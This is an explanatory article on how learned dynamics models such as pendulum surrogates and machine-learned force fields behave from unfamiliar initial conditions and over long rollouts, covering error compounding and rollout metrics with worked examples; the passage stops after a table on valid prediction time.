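# Testing learned dynamics models outside their training range: initial conditions, long-horizon error and what the results show

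## What is a learned dynamics model, and when is a test outside its training range?

A dynamical system is anything whose condition changes over time according to a fixed rule, such as a swinging pendulum, a drone in flight or the atmosphere. A learned dynamics model is a computer program, usually a neural network, that researchers fit to recordings of such a system to predict what it will do next. Engineers use these models in place of slow simulations of fluids and structures, roboticists use them to test a robot's actions in software first, and weather services use them to forecast. The most useful predictions are often for conditions missing from the recordings, such as a design nobody has built, a manoeuvre the robot has never performed or a storm stronger than any in the archive. Accuracy on familiar data does not establish accuracy in those conditions, and testing for it requires careful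 definitions.

### The state and the rule that moves it

The state of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. A pendulum needs two: its angle θ, measured from hanging straight down, and its angular velocity ω. The angle alone would not do, because a pendulum at 20° may be rising or falling. The state from which a prediction starts is the initial condition. For a pendulum with friction, Mouli, Alam and Ribeiro (2023), in *MetaPhysiCa*, write the rule as

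dθ/dt = ω
dω/dt = −α² sin θ − ρω

Here α² is gravity divided by the pendulum's length, and ρ sets the friction. Both are parameters, meaning they stay fixed while the state changes.

There are two common ways to learn such a rule from recordings, and Otness, Gjoka and colleagues, in *An Extensible Benchmark Suite for Learning to Simulate Physical Systems*, set them side by side. A next-state model takes the current state and returns the state one time step later. A rate-of-change model returns dx/dt, the speed and direction in which the state x is moving, and a numerical integrator turns that into motion. The simplest integrator, Euler's method, multiplies the rate by the time step Δt and adds the result to the current state:

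next state = x + Δt · (predicted rate at x)

The widely used fourth-order Runge–Kutta method (RK4) evaluates the rate four times within each step and combines the results, which makes its error much smaller.

A next-state model needs no integrator, but it works only at the time step of its training data, as *From Classification to Regression* (2026) notes. A rate-of-change model should in principle work at any step size, but training can tie it to one. Suppose a quantity decays as dx/dt = −x and is recorded every 0.1 seconds. Starting from 1, the next recorded value is 0.905. A model trained through Euler's method must satisfy 1 + 0.1·r = 0.905, so it learns a rate of about −0.95 instead of the true −1. It reproduces the recordings perfectly at that step size but is wrong at every other.

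Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*. They trained networks on an oscillator recorded every 0.1 time units, then ran them at other time steps. The Euler-trained network's error was very low at 0.1 and rose sharply on either side, while the RK4-trained network's error fell as the step shrank and then levelled off. In *Learning to evolve by matching velocities*, Farenga and Manzoni (2026) found the same fault in every Euler-trained model they tried on three other systems. The fault disappeared when they fitted the network directly to the slopes between successive recorded states, at random points along the line joining them. So a model may have the form of a rate-of-change model but in effect be a next-state model.

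### A rollout, step by step

To predict more than one step ahead, the user feeds the model's output back in as its next input. The result is called a rollout, and its horizon is the number of steps or the length of time it covers. The table shows three steps for a frictionless pendulum one metre long, released from rest at 0.5 radians (29°). Each step uses the exact rate of change to advance the pendulum's state by 0.1 seconds with Euler's method.

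| Time (s) | Predicted angle (rad) | Predicted angular velocity (rad/s) | True angle (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | −0.470 | 0.477 |
| 0.2 | 0.453 | −0.940 | 0.409 |
| 0.3 | 0.359 | −1.369 | 0.302 |

After the first row, the calculation no longer uses the true pendulum's state, so nothing corrects the model's errors. The prediction for 0.2 seconds starts from the predicted state at 0.1 seconds, which is already off by 0.023 radians.

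### Four tests that share one name

The training range is the region of states that the training trajectories cover, including every state they pass through after their starting points. If the training trajectories come from a one-metre pendulum released from rest at angles up to 90° on either side, the range includes fast motion near the bottom (up to 4.4 radians per second) but only slow motion near 90°.

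Training constrains the model only inside this region. Farenga and Manzoni mapped the error of their learned rates over the whole state space of two systems and found that it was lowest where the training trajectories had run and grew with distance from them. Mathematical guarantees also depend on which states the training data cover. In *When do World Models Successfully Learn Dynamical Systems?*, Ross, Drygala and colleagues (2025) prove that networks can learn a system's step-by-step rule to any accuracy given enough trajectories, but they assume that the starting states come from a distribution that reaches every part of the state space.

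Papers use "out of distribution" for several kinds of departure from the training data. Suppose the training data are recordings of one pendulum, released from rest at angles up to 90° and followed for 10 seconds.

| Test | What changes | Pendulum example |
|---|---|---|
| New start from the training distribution | The release angle, within the range | Release at 40°, an angle absent from the recordings |
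| Start outside the training range | The release angle, beyond the range | Release at 175° |
| Changed system | The pendulum itself | Release at 40°, with a rod half as long again |
| Longer horizon | The length of the prediction | Release at 40°, predict 60 seconds |

The mildest of these changes is a new initial condition drawn from the training distribution, but a test can change other things at the same time. Krishnapriyan and colleagues show a network trained with the Euler method failing on pendulum initial conditions that were not in its training set. They trained it at a time step of 0.1 but tested it at 0.001, so the failure may be due as much to the new step size as to the new initial conditions.

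Mouli and colleagues test initial conditions outside the training range with a pendulum released between 0° and 90° in training and within 6° of straight up in testing. They also show why a standard network has trouble with such a test. A network trained on a damped pendulum matched the sine function within its training data but continued as a straight line far outside it. The difference is large near the top, where gravity's turning effect on the pendulum shrinks towards zero while the straight line continues. Their running example also changes the pendulum's parameters, so a failure on it could come from the new starting angle or the new parameters.

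Changing the system causes a different problem, because two pendulums of different lengths can be in the same state and move to different next states. A model that receives only the state cannot predict both correctly, so it must also be given the length or infer it from observed motion. *Disentangled Generative Models for Robust Dynamical System Prediction* (Fotiadis, Hu and colleagues, 2021) isolates this case by shifting a pendulum's length and gravity between training and test while drawing its starting angles and velocities from the same distribution. In *Learning the Right Abstraction* (2026), a vehicle model trained on rigid ground had a rollout error of 3.8% of the distance travelled when tested on rigid ground and 194% on a second type of terrain.

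A longer prediction horizon does not always bring new states. A pendulum with friction settles down, so its second minute contains nothing new, but a corroding alloy keeps changing. For one such process, *Towards Spatio-Temporal Extrapolation of Phase-Field Simulations with Convolution-Only Neural Networks* (2026) reports errors below 5% within the period covered by training and up to 15–20% after it. It also warns that the training data may not contain all the patterns that emerge later.

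Papers use "out-of-distribution" to mean different things, so readers have to check what each one varied. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) groups unseen initial conditions, held-out episodes and later times together as out-of-distribution, while *PIDM-DP* (2026) uses the term only for system parameters.

### Starting inside and ending outside

A rollout can start inside the training range and later leave it, sometimes because the true system does. If a motor pushes a pendulum in time with its swing, the arc widens, and a model trained on the first few seconds will soon have to predict motion at angles outside its training data.

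In other cases the true trajectory stays inside the training range but the prediction leaves it. This happens if the rollout in the table above is continued. The real pendulum would keep swinging to 29° on each side. Euler's method adds energy over each swing, so the predicted pendulum reaches 47° on the far side and 76° on the way back. After 27 steps it is moving faster than any pendulum released from 90° or below could move, and after 32 steps it is at 104°. A learned model would by then be predicting from states outside its training data, even though the test began well inside its range.

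Trained networks can also predict states that the real system cannot reach. Farenga and Manzoni modelled a freely rotating rigid body whose true states all lie on the surface of a sphere. The networks trained through Euler's method lost energy that the real body conserves, and their trajectories drifted off the sphere. Such predictions can still look plausible. According to *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a study of legged robots, a learned model can wrongly predict stable, successful motion in regions that its training data cover poorly, even when it is highly accurate on the training distribution.

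### What "outside" means with many variables

With one variable, the training range is an interval, and a test value is outside the range if it falls outside that interval. But *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "outside". A point may be impossible under the distribution that produced the data, or it may lie where the sample has few points or none. Someone testing a model usually has only the sample, and so uses the second meaning.

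Definitions of the training range can disagree even with only two variables. The simplest check compares each variable with its own minimum and maximum in the training data. Suppose the one-metre pendulum is at 80° and moving outwards at 4 radians per second. Recordings of releases from up to 90° contain both values, but never together, because a pendulum in those recordings passes 80° at 1.8 radians per second at most. The per-variable check would count this state as inside the training range, even though the pendulum will swing on to about 130°.

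The convex hull is stricter. It is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training state, so each point in it is a weighted average of training states. The hull excludes the fast pendulum at 80°, but it includes gaps between training states. Suppose every recording shows a frictionless pendulum released between 60° and 90°. A pendulum hanging still at the bottom would lie in the middle of the hull, although every recorded pendulum passes through the bottom at 3.1 radians per second or more.

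The hull is not a useful test in high dimensions. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. For large d, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the sample has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points, which is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. In their experiment with images of handwritten digits, projected onto random directions, 83% of the test images fell inside the training hull in 10 dimensions, 12% in 20 and none in 30. The same problem arises for data along a thin curve, such as a trajectory, if the curve bends through many dimensions. The state of a weather model, with millions of variables, would fall outside the training hull every day. Since image classifiers work well on points outside the hull, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that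 hull membership is a poor guide to how a model will perform.

Distance to the nearest training state avoids both problems because it detects gaps in the training data and still gives a graded measure in many dimensions. Using it requires choosing a distance threshold and the relative scale of different units, such as how many radians count as much as one radian per second.

When a system is controlled, the training data need to cover actions as well as states. In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026), a simulated vehicle's training data were densest near an obstacle but excluded crashes, so almost every recorded action there steered away from it. The model therefore had very little data on what other steering would do near the obstacle.

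None of these measures gives the model's error. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned model of a simulated cart balancing a pole was accurate well outside the region that the method had marked as trustworthy. A state's distance from the data is a reason to test the model there, but it does not replace the test.

### Attractors, basins and chaos

Another way to draw the boundary is by where trajectories end up. An attractor is a set of states that trajectories settle into and then stay in. For a pendulum with friction, it is the single state of hanging still; for other systems, it may be a repeating cycle or something more complicated. The basin of attraction is the set of all initial conditions that lead to a given attractor. A system with two or more attractors is multistable. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) point out in *Out-of-Domain Generalization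 in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* that even a damped pendulum driven by a motor can be multistable, because it may settle into different lasting motions under the same drive depending on how it starts.

Göring and colleagues propose basins as the natural domains for such tests. A new start is in domain if the training data includes trajectories from its basin, because the long-run behaviour is the same, and out of domain otherwise. This classification can differ from one based on distance. An undriven pendulum with friction released at 175° starts far from recordings that stop at 90°, yet it comes to rest in the same place. In a multistable system, two nearly identical states on either side of a basin boundary have different long-run behaviour. The choice of definition depends on the purpose, since basins matter for predicting where the system will settle, while distance matters more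 for predicting the path it takes.

Some attractors are chaotic, meaning that two trajectories that start almost together separate exponentially fast until they are unrelated, although both remain on the attractor. A driven pendulum is chaotic at some settings, and so is the atmosphere. Göring and colleagues note that even a perfect model will eventually miss the true state by a wide margin, because nobody can measure the initial condition exactly. A large error late in a rollout of a chaotic system therefore doesn't prove that the model learned the wrong rule, even when the rollout never left the training range.

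## Why can small one-step errors become large ones?

Even a perfect model's predictions eventually diverge from the true path of a chaotic system, but many rollouts go wrong much sooner than chaos alone would explain, and some go wrong in systems that are not chaotic. How soon this happens depends on how much new error the model adds at each step and how much it amplifies existing error. Training and testing usually measure only the new error.

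### The error recursion

Let G be the true rule that takes a system from one state to the next, and let F be the learned model. Partway through a rollout the true state is x and the predicted state is y, so the error is x − y. One step later the error is

G(x) − F(y) = [G(x) − F(x)] + [F(x) − F(y)]

Here G(x) − F(x) is the one-step error, the mistake the model makes when it starts from the true state. The other bracket, F(x) − F(y), is the gap between the model's predictions from two different inputs. When x and y are close, that gap is nearly J·(x − y), where J is the model's Jacobian, a matrix that says how a small change in each input variable changes each variable of the predicted next state. This gives the recursion that Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, take as their starting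 point:

new error ≈ one-step error + J × old error

A rollout normally starts from the true state, with no error. If the successive one-step errors are ε₀, ε₁ and ε₂, the total error is ε₀ after one step, ε₁ + J₁ε₀ after two and ε₂ + J₂ε₁ + J₂J₁ε₀ after three. Every one-step error stays in the sum, multiplied by the Jacobians of all the later steps.

Each eigenvalue of J is a factor by which J stretches or shrinks an error in a particular direction (a complex eigenvalue also rotates it). If the largest has a size above 1, each multiplication by J makes some errors grow. For the pendulum that Euler's method advanced in steps of 0.1 seconds, both eigenvalues have size 1.048 near the bottom of the swing. Ten steps, about half a swing, multiply a displacement by 1.6, which is why a pendulum released at 29° reached 47° on the far side.

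### A hundred steps in one variable

With a single variable, the Jacobian is just a number, L. If the one-step error is always c, then

e(n+1) = L·e(n) + c

and, starting from zero error, e(n) = c(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1), or simply nc when L = 1. The table takes c = 0.001.

| L | Error after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.1 |
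| 1.05 | 0.013 | 0.21 | 2.6 |

All three models have the same one-step error, c, and their errors are still similar after ten steps. After a hundred steps, the largest error is 130 times the smallest. When L is above 1, reducing c delays large errors only briefly. At L = 1.05, the error passes 1 after 81 steps, and cutting c to a tenth delays that to step 128.

Assuming a constant one-step error c is pessimistic. If L were 1 and the errors had random signs, they would partly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.01 after 100 steps. But a deterministic model repeats the same error whenever it returns to the same state, so its errors may not cancel.

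For L below 1, the error levels off at c/(1 − L), which is 0.02 in the top row. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) observed this in trained networks in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*. They built linear systems with three variables, set all the eigenvalues of each system to a chosen value, and trained one-step models on 100 trajectories. In stable systems, the rollout error soon settled at a steady value. The error rose quickly as the eigenvalues approached 1, and beyond 1 it diverged too fast to plot. The number of variables and the network design had much less effect. This fits the recursion, because an accurate model has nearly the same Jacobian as the system it imitates.

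Part of the error in these experiments came from random pushes whose effect no model could have predicted, because it changed from trajectory to trajectory. Removing the pushes cut the error about a hundredfold but left the error curves with a similar shape. Lambert and colleagues note that in most of their simulations, the error levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control.

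### What one-step training leaves open

Teacher forcing, the usual one-step training, feeds the model true states and penalises the one-step error c. The loss does not include the Jacobian, which closely spaced data constrain only indirectly and loosely. Suppose two training states lie 0.02 apart and the model predicts the next state of each to within 0.001. If the two errors have opposite signs, the model's slope between those states can be off by as much as 0.002/0.02 = 0.1, which is the difference between L = 0.95 and L = 1.05. Outside the training range, the data constrain neither c nor L.

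In a model of plasma turbulence, one-step scores correctly identified the weakest field but did not reveal how strongly its update could amplify fluctuations. In *Surrogate modeling of drift-reduced Braginskii turbulence with resistivity-conditioned Koopman neural operators*, Shaa, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained separate networks for the density, electron temperature, electric potential and vorticity (local rotation) of a simulated plasma at the edge of a fusion device. In one-step tests, the networks accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the first three fields and 76% in vorticity. The researchers then examined the matrices that advance each field inside the networks and found that the vorticity update could multiply the power of fluctuations by 91 to 462 in a single step, depending on the measure, compared with at most 4 for the other fields. This amplification was not visible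 in single predictions because a function limits the size of the network's internal values. In a 12-step rollout, the vorticity error grew fastest.

### A pendulum released too high

The effect of starting outside the training range is easy to calculate for a frictionless pendulum. Choose units in which gravity divided by length is 1, so that the true acceleration is −sin θ. Suppose the recordings contain only small swings and the fitted rule is

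acceleration = −θ

At 0.3 radians (17°), the fitted rule gives −0.300 and the true rule gives −0.2955, an error of 1.5%. The error is smaller at smaller angles, so the model would do well in any one-step test inside its training range.

In this model every full swing, there and back, takes the same time. A real pendulum takes longer over wide swings. If it starts from rest at angle θ₀, the exact period formula is

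true period = model period / M

where M is the arithmetic–geometric mean of 1 and cos(θ₀/2). To find M, replace the two numbers by their average and by the square root of their product, and repeat until they agree. By the time the model has completed N swings, the real pendulum has completed N·M. The model is half a cycle ahead, and therefore at the wrong end of the arc, when N(1 − M) = 1/2, or N = 1/(2(1 − M)).

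| Release angle | Acceleration error at release | cos(θ₀/2) | M | Model swings until half a cycle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 rad (17°) | 1.5% | 0.9888 | 0.9944 | 89 |
| 2 rad (115°) | 120% | 0.5403 | 0.7525 | 2 |

For a pendulum one metre long, that is three minutes in one case and four seconds in the other.

The fitted rule neither amplifies nor damps errors, so L is 1 at every angle and the timing error adds up. The model gains 0.0056 of a cycle per swing after the small release and 0.25 after the large one, 44 times as much. All of this error comes from c. The model's L is also wrong if the pendulum starts near the top, where small differences between two real one-metre pendulums can grow by 37% every 0.1 seconds. Recordings of small swings don't show this growth.

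### Directions missing from the data

A model can also be unstable close to its training data, in directions along which that data never varied. *On instabilities in neural network-based physics simulators* (Floryan, 2024) shows why for the simplest case, a linear system and a single-layer linear network.

Suppose a system has two variables and friction drives the second to zero almost at once, so every recorded state has zero as its second entry. The network multiplies that entry by a weight. Because the entry is always zero, the weight never affects a training prediction, and gradient descent leaves it at its random initial value. If that value is 1.3, an error of 0.01 in the second variable grows to 1.9 in 20 steps, whereas in the real system it would die away.

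Floryan's general result is that the network's error along a direction shrinks at a rate proportional to the mean square of the data in that direction. A direction in which the data vary a tenth as much takes a hundred times as long to learn, and one with no variation is never learned. The model's behaviour in an unlearned direction depends on how the programmer drew the initial weights. With Glorot initialisation, a common scheme, a next-state model of finite size can start with eigenvalues above 1. In a rate-of-change model, each eigenvalue has an even chance of starting unstable.

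So strong damping in the real system can lead to an unstable model, because it removes the data the network needs to learn the damping. A rollout that starts among the recorded states moves in the direction missing from the data only through small errors, while one that starts away from them may be displaced in that direction from the first step.

The proof covers only linear systems. Floryan argues that nonlinear networks have the same gap, since they too are trained without data away from the recorded states, and cites published experiments consistent with this. The details must differ, however, because a nonlinear network uses the same weights for many inputs. Training therefore changes its behaviour even where there is no data, though not necessarily for the better.

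### Measuring amplification before a rollout

Ainslie and colleagues computed the Jacobians of 29 models of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard test case that describes chaotic waves along a line. The training data were 150,000 snapshots of the wave at 1,024 points, taken 0.001 time units apart. Two of the models were next-state models, which the researchers call direct-step models, and the other 27 were rate-of-change models. The researchers varied the integrator, the loss and the network, which was either a plain multilayer perceptron or a Fourier neural operator (a network that processes the state as a sum of waves). They computed each Jacobian only at the rollout's initial state.

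| Model | Largest eigenvalue, per step | Growth rate, per time unit | Error after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-step perceptron | 1.0493 | 48.1 | 0.59 |
| Direct-step Fourier operator | 1.0620 | 60.2 | 0.034 |
| Euler perceptron | 1.00018 | 0.18 | 0.0013 |
| Euler Fourier operator | 1.00020 | 0.20 | 0.00011 |

The errors are in normalised units, in which two unrelated states differ by about 1. None of the 27 integrator-based models had an error growth rate above 0.34. The equation's own rate of error growth, its Lyapunov exponent, is of the order of 0.1. The direct-step models' predictions stopped resembling the true trajectory at all within tens to hundreds of steps, which is less than one time unit. The errors of the integrator-based models at first grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

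An integrator keeps the current state and adds a small change, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus a correction proportional to the time step. With a step of 0.001, the eigenvalues can hardly be far from 1. Ainslie and colleagues point out that this would hold even for a model that had learned the wrong dynamics. They therefore compare their results with 1.00025, the value implied by the linear part of the equation, and the two Euler models in the table come close to it. Across all 27 models, though, the growth rates range from 0.004 to 0.34, compared with 0.25 for the reference value, so some models barely amplify errors. The real equation also removes the shortest waves within a single step, which the learned Jacobians do not do because all their eigenvalues are near 1.

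The eigenvalues explain only part of the differences in the table. Over ten steps, an eigenvalue of 1.0493 turns a constant one-step error c into 12.5c, compared with 10c without amplification. Yet the direct-step perceptron's error was more than 400 times that of the Euler perceptron. Most of that gap must come from larger one-step errors or from amplification that the largest eigenvalue does not capture, since some matrices enlarge an error for several steps even when their eigenvalues are modest. One-step error also separated the two Euler models, whose eigenvalues are almost equal. The perceptron, which had the larger one-step error, diverged from the true trajectory by about step 10,000, while the Fourier operator did not.

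An eigenvalue is hard to interpret without its time step. One integrator-based model had a largest eigenvalue of 1.0189 but remained stable to the end of the rollout, because each step covered 0.1 time units and the growth rate was only 0.187 per time unit. The study tested only one equation and two direct-step models, and its formula for error growth holds only for rollouts much shorter than one time unit.

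### Can a model be too stable?

A chaotic system amplifies errors, so a faithful model of it has to amplify them too. Splitting the error the other way makes this plain:

G(x) − F(y) = [G(x) − G(y)] + [G(y) − F(y)]

Here the real system enlarges the old error, and no choice of model can prevent that. A model that damps errors instead makes larger one-step errors. Suppose the real system moves two states from 1 unit apart to 1.05, while the model brings them to 0.95. The model's one-step errors at those two states then differ by 0.1, so at least one of them is 0.05 or more, fifty times the c in the worked example.

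The extreme case is a model that always predicts zero. Its Jacobian is zero, so its predictions can never blow up. Lambert and colleagues included one as a baseline, and on their linear systems its rollout error was comparable to that of the neural networks, although it would be useless for control. L should therefore match the real system's growth rather than be as small as possible.

*A Comparative Study of Accuracy and Rollout Stability of Temporal Surrogate Models* (Biswas, 2026) compares five architectures on three chaotic systems: a double pendulum, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and a two-dimensional fluid flow. Three are next-state models: a multilayer perceptron, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries an internal memory from step to step, and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which reads a window of past states. The other two, a neural ODE and a residual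 model called CoRD, compute a change and add it to the current state. All five had similar numbers of parameters, had the same one-step training, and received the trajectory's initial state as an extra input at every step. The table gives mean squared errors on two of the systems.

| Architecture | Double pendulum, first 2 s | Double pendulum, full 10 s | Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, early | Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, full |
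|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE | 0.060 | 2.11 | 0.054 | 0.231 |
| CoRD | 0.062 | 2.28 | 0.054 | 0.194 |
| Perceptron | 0.300 | 4.15 | 0.054 | 0.445 |
| LSTM | 2.061 | 7.15 | 0.061 | 0.552 |
| TCN | 2.297 | 6.33 | 0.072 | 0.903 |

On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the perceptron matched the two best models, the neural ODE and CoRD, early on but finished with about twice their error. Those two also had the lowest errors on the fluid flow. Biswas removed parts of CoRD one at a time and found that removing the step that adds the change to the current state hurt performance most. Ainslie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with time steps 750 times shorter, so the advantage does not depend on tiny steps alone.

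The LSTM shows that the Jacobian alone can be misleading. At true states, the largest eigenvalue of its Jacobian was typically below 1, which suggests that the model damps errors. Yet in rollouts, small disturbances grew faster in the LSTM than in most of the other models. Biswas attributes this to large one-step errors that carried the rollout to states where the model behaves differently than it does on the true trajectory. There may also be a simpler cause, since the Jacobian covered only the current state and an LSTM can also pass errors along through its memory.

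Biswas's comparison does not separate the effect of amplification from that of one-step error, because the neural ODE and CoRD also had the lowest one-step errors. The test trajectories came from the same distribution as the training data, so the comparison does not show which architecture would do best from unfamiliar initial conditions.

### Accurate forces, unstable simulations

Chemists face the same problem in molecular dynamics. A program computes the force on every atom, advances the simulation by about a femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond), and repeats this hundreds of thousands of times. Quantum-mechanical forces are accurate but slow to compute, so researchers train networks, called learned force fields or interatomic potentials, to predict them. These networks are rate-of-change models, and their force error corresponds to the one-step error.

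*Forces are not Enough* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) ran simulations with nine of the best-known models and recorded how long each lasted before it reached states no real material would enter, such as broken bonds in a molecule that should stay intact. The models often failed this test. In liquid water, GemNet-T had the lowest force error but lasted only 25 of 500 picoseconds. SphereNet, whose force error was 23 times as large, ran to the end, though it got the structure of the liquid wrong. NequIP had a low force error and remained stable throughout. Neither a shorter time step nor more training data made GemNet-T stable, although more data did lower its force error. This suggests that the instability came from the learned forces rather than the integrator. Force error was more informative in a solid battery material, where most of the models ran to the end and those with lower force errors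 also better predicted how fast lithium ions move.

A low average force error can hide a simulation failure that begins in a rare configuration. *Stability-Aware Training of Machine Learning Force Fields with Differentiable Boltzmann Estimators* (Raja, Amin et al., 2024) describes force fields that are accurate almost everywhere but badly wrong in a few regions. A long simulation eventually enters one of these regions, drifts away from the training data and may never recover.

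Newer work has again found that lower force error does not guarantee a more stable simulation. In *Beyond Force Metrics* (2025), GemNet-T's force error fell smoothly during training, but its simulations did not reliably last longer. Usman, Suleymanova and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals*, trained five models on 1,000 configurations of a 149-atom cadmium selenide cluster and tested whether each could run a stable simulation for a nanosecond. Allegro had the lowest force error, 12–14 meV/Å, but was still unstable after the researchers added 95 configurations chosen to correct its weaknesses. NequIP ran for the full nanosecond with no additions, and MACE did so after 34. PaiNN and SchNet never became stable, and SchNet also had the largest force error. The 2,000 configurations used to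 measure force error came from the same 7.5-picosecond simulation as the training data. The stability test lasted more than 130 times as long, so the models had far more opportunity to leave the region where their force error had been measured.

Force error is a better guide to simulation accuracy for foundation potentials, which developers train on large collections of different materials. *Dyna-Mat* (Gawkowski, Artrith and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 of them with 17 quantum-mechanical simulations of solids, each up to about 21 picoseconds long. On average, models with lower force errors also reproduced the materials' structure and vibrations better. But UMA-M-P1, from the newest group of models, had a 21.5% error in the spacing of atoms in a platinum–cobalt alloy, while the worst of the oldest group had 12.2%. Predicted pressure also did not improve steadily from one generation to the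 next. Force error therefore helps in choosing between models, but a low force error does not guarantee accuracy for a particular material. Large differences in force accuracy may also matter little. In *Benchmarking machine-learning interatomic potentials using classical force fields* (2026), models of unequal accuracy mostly predicted similar atomic structures, although some of one type were unstable.

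Developers now often run the simulation as part of the test. *MLIPAudit* (2025) includes runs of 100,000 steps, or 100 picoseconds, and checks them for sudden jumps in temperature and drifting hydrogen atoms. *Accuracy and Efficiency Benchmarks of Pretrained Machine Learning Potentials for Molecular Simulations* (2026) uses runs of the same length, raises the temperature to 400 K so that faults appear sooner, and checks for broken bonds at the end. *E2Former-V3* (2026) uses runs of up to a nanosecond and argues for reporting failures as well as averages.

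These runs are slow, so a faster warning of instability would be useful. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) proposes measuring how smoothly the predicted forces vary. Like the Jacobian, this measure describes how the model responds to small changes in its input. It takes about 40 minutes to compute, compared with 40 hours for the simulations, and it tracked stability in high-temperature runs. So far, that evidence comes from three variants of one architecture.

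## How should error over many steps be measured?

One-step error is a poor guide to accuracy over many steps, so testers need to score the whole rollout. Different measures can rank the same models differently. Some compare the predicted state with the true state at each time step. Others ignore timing and compare how often the model and the real system visit each part of the state space.

### Distance from the true state

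Let xₙ be the true state after n steps and yₙ the predicted one. The simplest measure is the distance between them at a chosen horizon H:

error at horizon H = |y_H − x_H|

The bars stand for straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences in all the variables. Testers usually average this distance over many starting states. This measure suits a user who needs a prediction for one particular moment, but the score can depend heavily on the moment chosen. For example, the small-swing pendulum model from the previous section gains about a quarter of a cycle with every swing when the release angle is 2 radians. After one, two, three and four of the model's swings, its angle is wrong by 2.0, 4.0, 2.1 and 0.003 radians. By the fourth swing it is a full cycle ahead, so the model would score almost perfectly if tested only at that horizon.

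Averaging over the whole rollout removes the dependence on a single moment:

average error = (|y₁ − x₁| + … + |y_H − x_H|) / H

Many papers instead report the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared distances, or its square root, the root mean square error (RMSE). Squaring gives large errors more weight.

An average does not show when the errors occurred. In the one-variable example with L = 1.05, the average error over 100 steps is 0.53. The error stays below that average for the first 67 steps, and the last 20 steps contribute 64% of the total error. A model with a constant error of 0.53 would get the same score, although it would be useless even for short predictions.

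### Relative and normalised error

States mix quantities such as angles and velocities, and systems differ in size, so testers usually divide the error by some typical scale. Relative error divides it by the size of the true state:

relative error = |y − x| / |x|

Relative error depends on where the scale's zero is. An error of one degree is 3.7% of 27 °C but 0.33% of the same temperature in kelvin. Relative error also becomes very large whenever the true state is close to zero. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, therefore reports a normalised RMSE alongside the relative error of a learned simulator for a four-legged robot.

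Normalised RMSE divides the RMSE by the standard deviation σ of the true data, which measures how far a variable typically strays from its mean:

normalised RMSE = RMSE / σ

With one variable, a forecast that always predicts the mean scores 1. Suppose a rollout of a chaotic system still moves realistically, but its predicted states and the true states are now independent draws from the same distribution, with variance σ². Their average squared difference is σ² + σ² = 2σ², so the score is √2, or about 1.41.

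Late in a rollout, then, a perfect simulator scores worse than a constant prediction. Choosing models by their late RMSE therefore favours those whose predictions fade towards the average. *ChaosNexus* (2025), which presents a forecasting model for chaotic systems, adds a measure of frequency content because moment-by-moment errors can miss distortions in smooth predictions.

A prediction can also be physically absurd even when it is only a moderate distance from the true state. Zhou, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Model Predictive Control*, tested learned models of simulated walking and running robots on 1,024 sequences of 256 steps. They measured the root mean square error in the non-velocity coordinates, and they warn that several useless predictions would have an error of about 1.0 or less. In one, all of a robot's limbs share the same centre of mass. In another, the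 joints are at such unreasonable angles that the simulator would end the run. In a third, HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, lies upside down and cannot recover. Zhou and colleagues consider the measure more informative when errors are small.

A direct check for impossible or irrecoverable states avoids this problem. The tests of molecular simulations for broken bonds are checks of this kind.

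### Errors in conserved quantities

If a physical law keeps some quantity constant, testers can check a rollout without knowing the true trajectory. For a frictionless pendulum one metre long, the energy per kilogram is

E = ½ω² + 9.8(1 − cos θ)

and the relative energy error after n steps is

energy error = |E(yₙ) − E(x₀)| / E(x₀)

In the Euler rollout that started at 29°, the energy is about 2.6 times its initial value at the first turning point and 6.2 times at the next, so the fault is obvious even without a recording for comparison.

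A small energy error is only weak evidence that a model's predictions are accurate. When the model fitted to small swings starts at 0.3 radians, its energy error never exceeds 0.8%, yet after 89 swings it predicts that the pendulum is at the wrong end of its arc. A model that predicted no movement would conserve energy perfectly. In a system with friction or a motor, energy should change, so the test has to compare the predicted change with the correct one.

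### Valid prediction time and the logarithmic law

Instead of fixing the horizon and measuring the error, a tester can fix the error and measure the horizon. The valid prediction time is the first moment at which the error exceeds a chosen tolerance. Fumagalli, Lüdge and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Performance Measures using Global Properties of Attractors*, use

valid prediction time = first t at which |y(t) − x(t)|² / (total variance of x) > 0.4

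where the total variance is the sum of the variances of all the variables.

For a chaotic system, this time follows from the rate at which errors grow. On average, a small initial error e₀ grows as

e(t) = e₀ · exp(λt)

where λ is the system's largest Lyapunov exponent. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, in which the error grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. Setting e(T) equal to the tolerance Δ and solving for T gives

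T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/e₀)

| Initial error as a share of the tolerance | Valid prediction time, in Lyapunov times |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.3 |
| 1/100 | 4.6 |
| 1/1,000 | 6.9 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 13.8 |

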